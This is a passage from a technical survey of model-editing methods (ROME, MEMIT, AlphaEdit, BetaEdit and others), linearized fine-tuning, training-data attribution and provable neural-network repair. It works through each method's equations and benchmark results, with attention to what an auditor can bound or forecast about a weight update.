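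*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) also points out the starting assumption, which is hard to test because training does not leave behind a list of keys and values. An editor can make the assumption true by definition if she counts the layer's current outputs as the old values, but she then preserves the layer's mistakes too.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, numbers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Gradient descent finds a target vector for the top layer of the range. Then, starting from the lowest layer, the editor applies the formula to close part of the gap to that target, reruns the model, and moves up to the next layer. It has to rerun the model because changing a layer alters the keys that reach the layers above it. A full MEMIT edit is therefore a series of closed-form solutions with runs of a nonlinear network between them, and no single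 formula describes the whole edit. MEMIT works much better than repeated ROME. After the same 10,000 edits, 96.7% held, and accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%.

### AlphaEdit: protecting keys with a projection

MEMIT trades damage to old knowledge against success on new facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade-off. They take K₀ from about 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia and require ΔK₀ = 0, so that every protected key keeps exactly its old output. The updates that satisfy this act only along directions at right angles to all the protected keys, which together form the null space. A projection matrix P removes everything else, and the best remaining update is

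Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits and the identity matrix I comes from a penalty on the size of the update.

If we protect the key (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier two-dimensional store, the only direction at right angles to it is (0.8, −0.6). Leaving the size penalty aside, the update that sends (1,0) to (1,1) then adds 1 and −0.75 to the bottom row of W. The output for the protected key changes by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, but the output for (0,1), which ROME did not change, shifts by −0.75. The projection has moved the disturbance from a protected key to an unprotected one. Protecting (0,1) as well would rule out any edit, because no direction is at right angles to both keys.

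The projection can also weaken the edit when the edited key lies largely along protected directions, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains. In the example, restoring the size penalty leaves the edited key only 39% of the way to its target.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 using CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. With AlphaEdit, 98.9% of the edits succeeded, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. CounterFact also has questions about closely related subjects, whose answers should stay the same. The model scored 89.5% on these before editing and 67.9% after editing with AlphaEdit. On zsRE, which tests unrelated facts, the score did not fall (31.9% before and 32.6% after), so an auditor who tested only unrelated facts would have missed the damage. Overlap between keys is a likely reason for the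 difference, since similar subjects should have similar keys.

### Why the protected outputs move anyway

AlphaEdit's guarantee depends on a null space that usually doesn't exist. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit*, a paper accepted at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI, that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank. This means the protected keys together span the whole space, so the only update that affects none of them is zero. Full rank is unsurprising in GPT-2 XL, where a key has 6,400 entries and there are 100,000 protected facts.

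AlphaEdit instead uses an approximation, treating directions with very small eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ as empty. Each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the protected keys along one direction. Liu and colleagues give 0.02 as an example threshold, while Fang and colleagues give 0.01 in a footnote.

Liu and colleagues measure the total distance by which edits have moved outputs they were meant to leave alone. This preservation error is ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, where K₀ holds the protected keys and V₀ their original outputs. The paper calls it "knowledge leakage", but it concerns one layer's outputs, not decisions outside a declared scope. Over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit's preservation error kept growing and was often larger than that of MEMIT, which has no projection.

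Even with this approximation, the preservation error cannot exceed √ε times the size of the accumulated update, or about 14% of that size when the threshold ε is 0.02. This is because the protected keys have a total squared length of at most ε along any direction that AlphaEdit leaves open. The bound covers the layer's outputs on the sampled keys, but it gets weaker as edits accumulate, so an editor has to control the size of the update as well as its direction.

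Experiments by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *FisherEdit* suggest the same. On Llama 3, only a few dozen directions exceeded AlphaEdit's default threshold, so the projection removed almost nothing. Switching the projection off barely changed the results in most of the settings they tried, but performance collapsed when they made the size penalty very weak. When they lowered the threshold to protect more directions, related facts survived better but many fewer edits succeeded, as the two-dimensional example suggests.

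### BetaEdit over 10,000 edits

Liu and colleagues tested editors on up to 10,000 edits, applied one at a time, which is harder than applying them in batches. All three editors in the table accounted for earlier edits. The figures are the percentage of edited CounterFact facts for which the new answer became the model's top prediction.

| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
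| Llama 3 (8B) | 300 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 96.8 |
| | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
| | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 300 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0 | 90.3 |
| | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 300 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

A zero here generally means that the whole model has broken. Liu and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, and scored it by macro-F1, which averages performance over the answer options. In their tests of history-aware editing, Llama 3 scored about 60 after 300 edits. Collapsed models scored 10, which a model would get by always choosing the same letter if the four letters were equally common. GPT-J scored only about 25 after 300 edits, roughly what guessing would give, so MMLU could reveal a collapse in that model but little of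 any milder damage.

BetaEdit restores the term that AlphaEdit dropped. It works inside the approximate null space but again penalizes any movement of the protected outputs:

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(λ₂I + (K₁K₁ᵀ + C)P)⁻¹, with C = λ₁K₀K₀ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ.

It also recomputes P from C every 1,000 edits, so that the projection covers earlier edits too. Llama 3 had collapsed by 5,000 CounterFact edits when either change was missing, but with both it scored 59.0 on MMLU after 5,000 edits and 57.4 after 10,000. The weight λ₁ still needs tuning, since values of 0 or 10 led to collapse and 10,000 blocked many of the edits.

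Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why accounting for earlier edits protects general ability. Including the keys from those edits in the inverse shrinks each new update's component along those keys. They prove that this reduces the accumulated weight change, provided that no two updates oppose each other.

BetaEdit slows the damage but does not stop it. On Llama 3, accuracy on facts that should not have changed fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% after 10,000 edits. Protecting earlier edits also works best when each edit has its own subject. When the team instead attached edits to the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", 54.7% of them still worked on Llama 3 after 300 edits and none did after 2,000, even though the editing method accounted for earlier edits.

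In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, an independent replication, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) found a similar limit and a more worrying side effect. They applied CounterFact edits in batches of 100, and the original results held up at 2,000 edits. By 5,000, Llama 3 preferred the new answer to the old one only 49% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-J also fell to 48% but was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, which they could not explain. The edits targeted only facts, but at around 5,000 edits Llama 3's score also began to drop sharply on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound similar.

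How well the method works also depends on the model's architecture. AlphaEdit barely worked on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that in Gemma 2, a normalization step right after the edited layer rescales the update, so it no longer adds linearly to what later layers receive.

### Soft constraints with a running solution

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, drop exact requirements altogether. Their editor, RLSEdit, writes keys and values as rows and chooses the matrix W that minimizes

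Σᵢ‖KᵢW − Vᵢ‖² + λ²‖W − W₀‖² + μ²‖K₀W − V₀‖².

The first term covers every edit so far. The second penalizes distance from the original weights W₀, and the third is the squared preservation error times a coefficient. The objective is quadratic, so the editor can update the solution after each batch with the same Woodbury recursion that analytic continual learning uses for a head. The computation per update depends on the size of the new batch, not on how many edits came before. In timing tests over 10,000 edits, RLSEdit was 1.37 to 1.79 times as fast as AlphaEdit.

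An auditor can derive a limit on the preservation error from this objective. At W₀ the two penalties are zero, so the objective equals E, the total squared error of the original weights on all the edits. The minimum can't be higher than E, so the preservation error is at most √E/μ. The auditor can compute this limit once the targets Vᵢ are fixed, before anyone solves for the new weights. If each edit requires a change of similar size, a hundred times as many edits make the limit ten times as large.

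After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100, RLSEdit had an efficacy of 89.9%, compared with 66.8% for AlphaEdit. On related facts that should have stayed the same, the scores were 60.6% and 51.8%. The advantage nearly disappeared on Qwen2.5, where efficacy was 94.5% for RLSEdit and 94.1% for AlphaEdit, and AlphaEdit preserved related facts slightly better. Older edits also became less effective, and after all 10,000 edits to Llama 3, RLSEdit's score on the first 500 was 71.2%. The larger batches make these figures hard to compare with BetaEdit's. Qwen2.5 did best with λ set to 0, so developers would have to tune the penalties for each model.

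Yang and colleagues base their penalty on the model's predictions instead of one layer's outputs, to try to account for what later layers do with a change. Their method, FisherEdit, penalizes changes to a parameter more when its Fisher information is higher, meaning that the parameter affects the model's predictions more strongly. For small updates, a penalty with the full Fisher matrix approximates the KL divergence between the old and new models on a reference set. FisherEdit uses only the matrix's diagonal, estimated from 1,000 exam questions. After 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, it scored 75.7% on related facts, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit and 72.2% for FisherEdit with all parameters weighted equally. The gain is modest, and the approximation is not guaranteed to hold for large updates.

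### Edits that are safe until someone merges them

*FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) studied organizations, such as hospitals, that edit separate copies of one model and then combine the results without sharing their data. Each organization used AlphaEdit, and each update stayed almost perfectly inside the approximate null space. A standard merging method then multiplied each update by a matrix of weights before adding them up. This multiplication moved the updates partly out of the null space, and the part outside amounted to 14% of the merged update's size. On GPT-2 XL, with 5,000 edits split among ten organizations, edit success was 17.4 points lower than when all the edits were made in one place, and the score on neighboring facts was 4.2 points lower.

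A plain average would have kept the merged update inside the null space, because multiplying an update by a single number doesn't change its direction. Sugawara and Okada derive a different merging rule that exactly reproduces AlphaEdit on the pooled edits, as long as each organization solves for its update once and all of them compute their keys on the same version of the model. An auditor who approved each organization's update separately would still need to check the merging rule.

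### Facts that should change together

Suppose someone edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model should then also place the tower in Italy and stop recommending the Paris metro to get there, but the height it gives for the tower should not change. Researchers call these changes to linked facts ripple effects.

The editing formulas work through overlap between keys, which reflects how similarly the network encodes two subjects. They do not represent whether one fact follows from another, so an edit can leave a linked fact unchanged. The model may answer "Which landmarks are in Rome?" without producing a key close to the edited one, because the question does not name the Eiffel Tower. "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" does produce such a key, but the search for v\* optimized the answer about the city, so the country may or may not change. The edit may also wrongly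 shift another Paris landmark toward Rome if its key is similar to the Eiffel Tower's.

Yang and colleagues used a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues built in 2024 to evaluate ripple effects. After 1,000 edits to the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3, AlphaEdit scored 96.7% on the edits but only 33.4% on specificity, which measures how well an editor preserves what should stay the same. FisherEdit scored 42.3% on specificity. An editor with only 6.9% edit success scored 82.6% on specificity, which suggests that the successful editors caused most of this damage.

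### Is "only the target changed" well defined?

These measurements depend on what counts as a correct edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) argues that model editing has weak theoretical foundations. Researchers have treated it as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new, so it shares that problem's difficulties. The paper lists twelve open problems concerning the definition of the task, the benchmarks, and the assumption that language models have beliefs to edit. One is that developers want to be able to make any edit, although some edits have many unknown consequences. Another is that researchers have used highly imprecise claims, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", as facts to edit.

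The Eiffel Tower edit shows why logic alone can't settle the consequences. A model that accepts "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", "Rome is in Italy" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France" must drop one of them to be consistent. Most people would drop the last, because they hold some beliefs more firmly than others, but dropping the second would also work, and the edit request doesn't specify which beliefs to hold more firmly. It also doesn't specify whether someone moved the tower to Rome or it was always there, which affects the right answers about Paris in 1900. MEMIT defines conflict much more narrowly. Two requests conflict only if they give different objects for the same subject and relation, so a request to put the tower in Rome doesn't conflict with one to put it in France.

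Developers can reasonably reply that when a new fact is true, such as a company replacing its chief executive, they can look up what else has changed. Deciding what else should change is hardest for invented facts like those in CounterFact, which researchers use because a model is unlikely to know them already. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* proposes testing editing methods more formally in a semi-synthetic setting.

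An overseer could also judge the edit by Usama and Qadir's declared scope instead of by beliefs. "Only the target changed" would then mean that no input outside the scope got a new answer. This makes the claim testable, but the developer still has to decide which consequences to include. If she declares only questions about the tower's city, a model that correctly places the tower in Italy fails the test, because questions about its country are outside the scope. If she declares every question that mentions the tower, the test won't count a wrong new answer about its height as leakage.

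## Can the fine-tuning of a whole network be treated as linear?

An edit to one layer changes that layer's output by an amount that can be calculated exactly, but no formula describes how the later layers transform that change. Linearization covers all the layers at once by treating the network's final score as a linear function of a small change to the weights. The calculation is exact for this linear function but only approximate for the network itself.

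### The tangent kernel

Write θ₀ for the current weights, u for a change to them, and f(x; θ) for one of the network's scores on the input x. The first-order approximation is

f(x; θ₀ + u) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)u.

The Jacobian, J(x), has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the score changes as that weight changes. The right-hand side is tangent to the network's true score at θ₀. It is linear in u but as nonlinear in x as the original network, because both f(x; θ₀) and J(x) are computed by running that network.

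Fitting u to new data by least squares is the same ridge regression that refits a head. J(x) takes the place of the features, and the target for each example is the current model's error on it, r = y − f(x; θ₀). If J stacks the rows for all the training examples and σ is the penalty on the size of u, the best change is

u = (JᵀJ + σI)⁻¹Jᵀr = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + σI)⁻¹r.

The first version inverts a matrix with one row per weight, which is infeasible for billions of weights. The second gives the same answer by inverting a matrix with one row per training example. Its entries, k(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ, are values of the neural tangent kernel. The kernel is large when the same weight changes raise the scores of both inputs. After one small training step on x′, the score of x changes in proportion to k(x, x′) times the error on x′.

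With K = JJᵀ, and k(x, X) for the kernel values between x and each training example, the fitted model's score for any input is

f(x; θ₀) + k(x, X)(K + σI)⁻¹r.

Statisticians call this kernel regression. Gradient descent on the linear model also leads to a kernel regression solution if the steps are small enough. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) shows this for a network with a simplified form of attention.

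The matrix K gets large when the model has many outputs, because it has a row for each output of each example. A yes-or-no classifier with 10,000 examples needs 10,000 rows, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs 100 million rows for 1,000 tokens of training text. Developers can avoid building K by training the linear model with gradient descent. The linear model still has a single best solution because of the penalty, but an auditor has to check that training got close to it.

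### Two weights multiplied together

Linearization is inexact even for a network with two weights, such as f = a·b·x. Start at a = b = 1 and take the input x = 1, so that the output is 1 and J = (1, 1). If both weights rise by 0.1, the approximation predicts 1.20 and the network gives 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. If both rise by 1, the approximation predicts 3 and the network gives 4. The approximation leaves out the product of the two changes, which is 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second, so an update ten times as large makes the error a hundred times as large.

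If a developer wants an output of 3, the closed form without a penalty gives the larger update. The kernel value is 1 + 1 = 2 and the error to correct is 2, so u = (1, 1). Ordinary training toward 3 would stop with both weights near 1.73, because 1.73 squared is about 3. The linear model and ordinary training both reach the target, but a developer who copies the closed-form weights into the original network gets an output of 4.

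The kernel also changes, from 2 at the start to 8 at a = b = 2. Researchers call training "lazy" when the kernel hardly changes, and only lazy training is close to kernel regression with the original kernel. Low-rank adapters can have the same error as the two-weight network because they multiply two trained matrices.

Width makes training lazier. Suppose the network adds up 100 such products instead of using one. Each weight then has to move by only 0.01 to raise the output by 2. The approximation predicts 102 and the network gives 102.01, so the error has fallen from 1 to 0.01. Theorists have proved general versions of this. According to *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), the approximation holds throughout training for infinitely wide networks that start from random weights and use squared loss. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*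 (2026) proves that the kernel also stays stable for pretrained transformers if they are wide enough. Whether a particular model is wide enough for a particular update has to be measured.

### Deploying the linearized model

A developer can avoid the approximation error by deploying the linearized model. Its output is f(x; θ₀) + J(x)u, so an update u changes any score by exactly J(x)u. The effects of two updates from the same starting weights add. *LQF* (2020) points out that, with squared loss, developers can also compute exactly how one training example affected one prediction.

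This extends nearly everything a refitted head offers to all the weights, but an audit takes more computation. J(x) has as many entries as the model has weights, so an auditor can't store it for each logged input as she would store a head's features, and she has to run the whole log again for each new u. The exactness also holds only for the scores on a given input, not for a whole reply, because each token changes the input for the next.

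According to *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), a linearized model also takes longer to run, usually two or three times as long as the original, because the computer has to carry a derivative through every operation. The developer has to store both θ₀ and u as well.

Accuracy depends on how far the new task is from what the network already does. *LQF* found that plainly linearized image classifiers were less accurate than ordinary fine-tuned ones. On most datasets they were only slightly better than classifiers with only the head retrained, which makes the extra computation hard to justify. The paper then proposed changes to the training method. *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (2023) got better results by linearizing only the last one or seven attention blocks of an image model. These partly linearized models matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary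 fine-tuning on most datasets that were close enough to the pretraining data.

Developers have to train the linear model directly to get this accuracy. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) found that the linear model does worse when it uses a weight change taken from ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers are now trying the approach on language models. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a separate linear update around one fixed model for each of several alignment objectives.

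### How closely ordinary fine-tuning follows the linear model

When linearization serves only as a forecast, users run an ordinary fine-tuned network and avoid the extra computation a linearized one needs. The auditor then needs to know how far the fine-tuned network departs from the linear one. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) studies this by adding a penalty to the training loss, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², that pulls the weights toward their starting values.

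They prove that the weights can move at most 2LE/λ under the penalty, where E is the size of the model's error before training and L is the fastest rate at which its outputs change with its weights. The proof assumes squared loss, gradient descent in very small steps, and a network whose outputs and gradients change at a limited rate near θ₀. Under the same assumptions, they bound the gap between the fine-tuned network's outputs and the linear model's. That bound keeps growing with training time, and no choice of λ brings it to zero, because the proof compares the penalized network with a linear model trained without the penalty.

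They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using rank-8 adapters. In one task, CoLA, the model judged whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another, SST-2, whether a film review is positive. The experiments used the standard cross-entropy loss and the AdamW optimizer, which the theorems don't cover. The table shows how far the weights moved, the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and its linear counterpart, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

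| Task | Penalty λ | Distance moved | KL divergence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 0.106 | 74.6 |
| | 10 | 0.35 | 0.138 | 79.6 |
| | 5 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 80.4 |
| | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.196 | 80.2 |
| | 0 | 0.96 | 0.210 | 79.7 |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 0.320 | 89.3 |
| | 10 | 0.34 | 0.433 | 91.2 |
| | 5 | 0.37 | 0.476 | 91.5 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.560 | 93.0 |
| | 0 | 2.52 | 0.540 | 91.6 |

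Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a moderate penalty brings the two models closer with little loss of accuracy. That is fair for CoLA, but the models remain far apart on SST-2. Their divergence of 0.54 is what the formula gives when one model is 99% sure of an answer and the other is 55% sure. Even the strongest penalty left a divergence of 0.32, and it lowered accuracy by more than 3 points compared with the best setting. Distance from the starting weights is also an imperfect guide to the error. Removing the penalty moved the SST-2 weights more than three times as far as λ = 0.5 did, but slightly reduced the divergence. These averages don't show how many decisions differed, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

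The team also used the kernel to predict how well fine-tuning would work. They computed it on 32 training examples and took its condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. On Yelp reviews this took about 4 minutes, while fine-tuning took nearly 13 hours. Tasks with lower condition numbers tended to end with higher accuracy. With GPT-2, for example, CoLA had a condition number of 83 and an accuracy of 71.0%, while two sets of reviews had condition numbers of 36 and 35 and accuracies of 87.4% and 87.6%. But when the team varied which parts of RoBERTa they trained on Yelp, the condition number ranged from 39 to 4,167 while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. At best, the condition number can be used to rank tasks by difficulty, but not to predict what the updated model will answer.

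Their theory covers only fine-tuning with the explicit penalty, which is narrower than their title suggests. They also note that earlier experiments by Malladi and colleagues found linear behavior in some fine-tuning runs but not in others. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) describes the same work as showing kernel behavior only when the prompts and the scale of training meet specific conditions.

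Forecasts seem more accurate when the update is small and the quantity being forecast is an average. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), the first-order forecast of how a single training step would change the loss was almost perfectly correlated with the actual change. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) tested longer runs, fine-tuning adapters on 50 random subsets of a group of tasks. The weights usually stayed within 10% of their starting values, and the forecast of the loss was off by less than 5% for language models of up to 34 billion parameters. Those models had already trained on all the tasks, so they had little left to learn. Teaching a model a new capability or a different manner may require larger changes to the weights.

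*ASCENT* (2026) uses the same approximation to forecast how much a fine-tuning update will change a safety score. It separates the forecast's error into one part from estimating the gradient and another from curvature. The curvature part grows with the square of the update's size, as in the two-weight network.

### Forecasting the effect of training data

A different linear approximation gives much better forecasts of ordinary training. It comes from data attribution, the study of how a model's behavior depends on its training examples. Each example has an importance weight, which is 1 if training includes it and 0 if it doesn't. The trained model's loss on a test input is a function of these importance weights, and its derivative with respect to each one shows how much that example contributed.

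*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes this derivative exactly by working backward through every step of the training run. It forecasts the effect of leaving out a group of examples by adding up their derivatives and reversing the sign. The method linearizes around a completed training run rather than the starting weights θ₀, so the weights can move far from θ₀ without spoiling the forecast. It requires only that the result of training respond almost linearly to small changes in the data.

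To test the forecasts, they retrained the model many times, each time removing a different random 1% of the training data. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between forecast and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with adapters to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The forecast losses were also close to the actual values. The forecasts got worse as more data was removed, noticeably so at 20%.

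*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, including Ilyas, 2026) tested MAGIC again, with 300 retrained models for each amount of data removed. For an image classifier of the same type, the correlations were lower, at 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, both correlations were above 0.99. The effects of small changes to fine-tuning data can thus be highly predictable without any restriction on the form of the update. But MAGIC was predicting the language model's loss on a single next token, which is far from predicting what the model would write in a conversation.

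The method requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the importance weights never cause abrupt changes in the derivative. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training routines aren't smooth and need adjusting, though it is often enough to start from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps. They also fix all the randomness, including the order of the data, so they forecast the result of repeating the same run with some data missing. The forecast leaves out the variation that a new random order would add.

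The computation required is a bigger obstacle for an overseer. Each test input takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so 500 test inputs would take as much as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. Chen and colleagues tried to share the computation between inputs. With a tenth of the backward runs, their best method's correlation when 1% of the data was removed was only 0.34 for the image classifier and 0.39 for the language model. With a fifth of the runs, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.55.

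For a single proposed update, training the candidate and running it on the 500 inputs takes less compute than MAGIC and is more accurate. MAGIC is worth the extra compute when someone wants to compare many possible changes to the data, because one derivative gives a prediction for every possible group of omitted examples. This makes it useful to a developer choosing what to train on, or to an investigator who wants to know which data caused an observed behavior.

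### From losses to behavior

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on open-ended replies. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned replies to about 45% of a set of mostly unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The team scored each example's contribution using approximations that need less compute than MAGIC, removed a fifth of the data, and retrained 12 times with different random seeds.

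Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed the rate. Removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%. When the team trained on only a tenth of the data, the highest-scoring tenth gave a rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, and the lowest-scoring tenth about 20 points below. The scores therefore contain information about conduct, but they rank examples and do not forecast the rate. They also worked best on the model that produced them, so an outsider who computed scores on an open model would learn less about a proprietary one.

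Most of these methods assume that the combined effect of training examples is the sum of their separate effects. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) argues that this assumption fails when many examples are removed, that more computation can't reduce the resulting error, and that tests with random removals may miss important cases such as closely related examples. Suppose 100 nearly identical examples teach a model one habit. Leaving out any one changes almost nothing, so the sum of the 100 separate effects is close to zero, but leaving out all of them removes the habit. Real updates often add or remove related data, such as everything collected for one new feature.

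*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of this assumption for whole training tasks. The researchers used linearization to estimate the results of training on many combinations of tasks, then fitted a curved function, rather than a linear one, to those estimates. Its correlation with the results of actually leaving tasks out was 25% higher than that of existing methods that add up separate effects.

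MAGIC also requires someone to choose the test inputs before the compute-intensive calculation. Gunn's own method would let an overseer choose what to measure afterward. It records higher-order derivatives of the training run in random directions, then uses them to predict the result of any suitable measurement if a given small set of examples had been left out of training. Gunn proves that the error can be made arbitrarily small if the measurement is stable, which roughly means that the higher-order effects of changing the data shrink fast enough. Computation and storage grow with the inverse square of the error, so an error of 0.01 would require storing the equivalent of 10,000 models, ignoring constants and logarithms. Gunn has checked the stability assumption only in minimal experiments with microgpt, a very small language model.

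## Can the effect of an update be bounded before it is made?

Linearization and data attribution forecast what an update will probably do, while a bound rules out every result beyond a stated limit. Researchers have found three ways to calculate a bound. A developer can solve for the smallest correction that is certain to fix the model's outputs on particular inputs, find a region of weights in which every model meets a requirement, or accept only updates that stay within a calculated distance of a model already known to be safe. So far, these methods have worked on small networks and on the last layers of large ones.

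### Separating a network's switches from its values

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For a given input, each unit is either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the output is a linear function of the input. Changing a weight changes the slope of that function, but it also moves the points at which units switch. This switching makes exact repair hard. Finding weights that correct even one layer is NP-hard, and solvers fail on all but tiny networks.

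*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) avoids the problem by keeping two copies of the weights. One copy never changes and determines which units are on. The other computes the values, and the repair changes a single layer of it. Because the repair doesn't affect which units are on, the output for any input is exactly linear in the change to that layer. This amounts to deploying a linearized model, as in the previous section, but with only one layer free to change.

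Their example is a small network that outputs −x for inputs between 0 and 1 and stays at −1 for inputs between 1 and 2. One unit contributes −x, and a second, which switches on at 1, adds x − 1. Suppose the output at x = 0.5, now −0.5, should lie between −1 and −0.8, and the output at x = 1.5, now −1, should lie between −0.2 and 0. If a and b are the changes to the two units' input weights, the new outputs are −0.5 − 0.5a and −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b. The requirements become four linear inequalities. Finding the smallest change that satisfies them is a linear program, a standard problem that software can solve exactly. The solution, a = 0.6 and b ≈ 1.13, gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

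The same weights would fail in the ordinary network, because the second unit would switch on at about 0.47 instead of 1, and the output at 0.5 would be −0.73, outside the required range. The two-copy network avoids this, but its output jumps from −1.6 to −0.47 at x = 1, where the original had no jump. The repair also changes the output for every positive input, although the developer specified only two of them.

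Fixed switches also let the method cover infinitely many inputs. Between two switching points the output is a straight line, so if both ends meet the requirement, every point between them does too. To keep the example network between −0.8 and −0.4 for all inputs from 0.5 to 1.5, the solver needs to check only 0.5, 1 (from both sides) and 1.5, and a = −0.2 is enough. With more input dimensions, the solver must check the corners of every linear piece, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Sotoudeh and Thakur's software handles one or two dimensions.

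The table shows the three networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired.

| Network | Parameters | What the repair guaranteed | Loss on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet (photographs) | 727,626 | Correct labels for 752 difficult images | 5.3 points of accuracy |
| Handwritten digits | 88,010 | Correct labels for 100 digits at every level of fog | 2.4 points of accuracy |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,350 | Correct advice on ten two-dimensional slices | None among 5,466 test points |

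SqueezeNet had labeled only 18.6% of the 752 images correctly. The solver found a repair in seven of the network's ten layers, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on one. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images lowered accuracy on other images by 13 to 15 points.

The guarantee covers only the inputs that the developer specifies. For the digits, one fine-tuning setup lost only slightly more accuracy on clear images than the repair did (3.2 points against 2.4) and gained much more on foggy images that neither method had been given (60.0 points against 42.9). Another fine-tuning setup lost 31.4 points on clear images. The solver finds the smallest change in the weights, which need not be the smallest or best change in behavior. The aircraft property covers a five-dimensional region, so repairing ten flat slices did not fix 290 of 5,466 other known errors. The property also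 allows either of two advisories, but a linear program can't express that choice, so Sotoudeh and Thakur had to pick one advisory for each point.

For a language model, the linear program would be very large. It needs a column for each weight in the layer and a row for each token that must score below the correct one. With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, correcting one token of one reply would take 16.8 million columns and 99,999 rows.

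### Patches that act in one region

A small weight change can still affect every output, as the example shows. The repair method REASSURE, introduced in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021), therefore leaves the original weights unchanged. It adds a patch that acts almost only in the linear region around the faulty input, where the same units are active as for that input.

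In their example, a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 should never output more than 2, but it outputs 2.6 at (0.9, 0.9). In the faulty region its output is 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1). A linear program finds the smallest correction, p = −½x₁ − ½x₂, which brings that corner down to exactly 2. To confine the correction, REASSURE builds a small network g that equals 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it. The patch is

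h = max(p + Kg − K, 0) − max(−p + Kg − K, 0),

where K is at least as large as p ever becomes in either direction. Inside the region, g is 1, the two K's cancel, and the patch equals p. Where g is 0, both terms are zero. Fu and Li prove that if g falls steeply enough, the patch changes nothing in linear regions that don't touch the repaired one, and never makes a correct neighboring region incorrect.

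REASSURE fixed 100 errors that a digit classifier had made on its test set, raising its accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%. The test set has 10,000 images, so the 100 repaired images account for the whole gain. The patches did no net harm on the other images, but apparently didn't help the network classify them either. Provable repair of the same 100 errors lowered accuracy to 96.1%.

On a simplified collision-avoidance network with about 3,000 parameters, REASSURE repaired 87 faulty regions and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%, while provable repair lowered it to 85.6%. Each region needed 66 new parameters on average, so the patches together had more parameters than the network.

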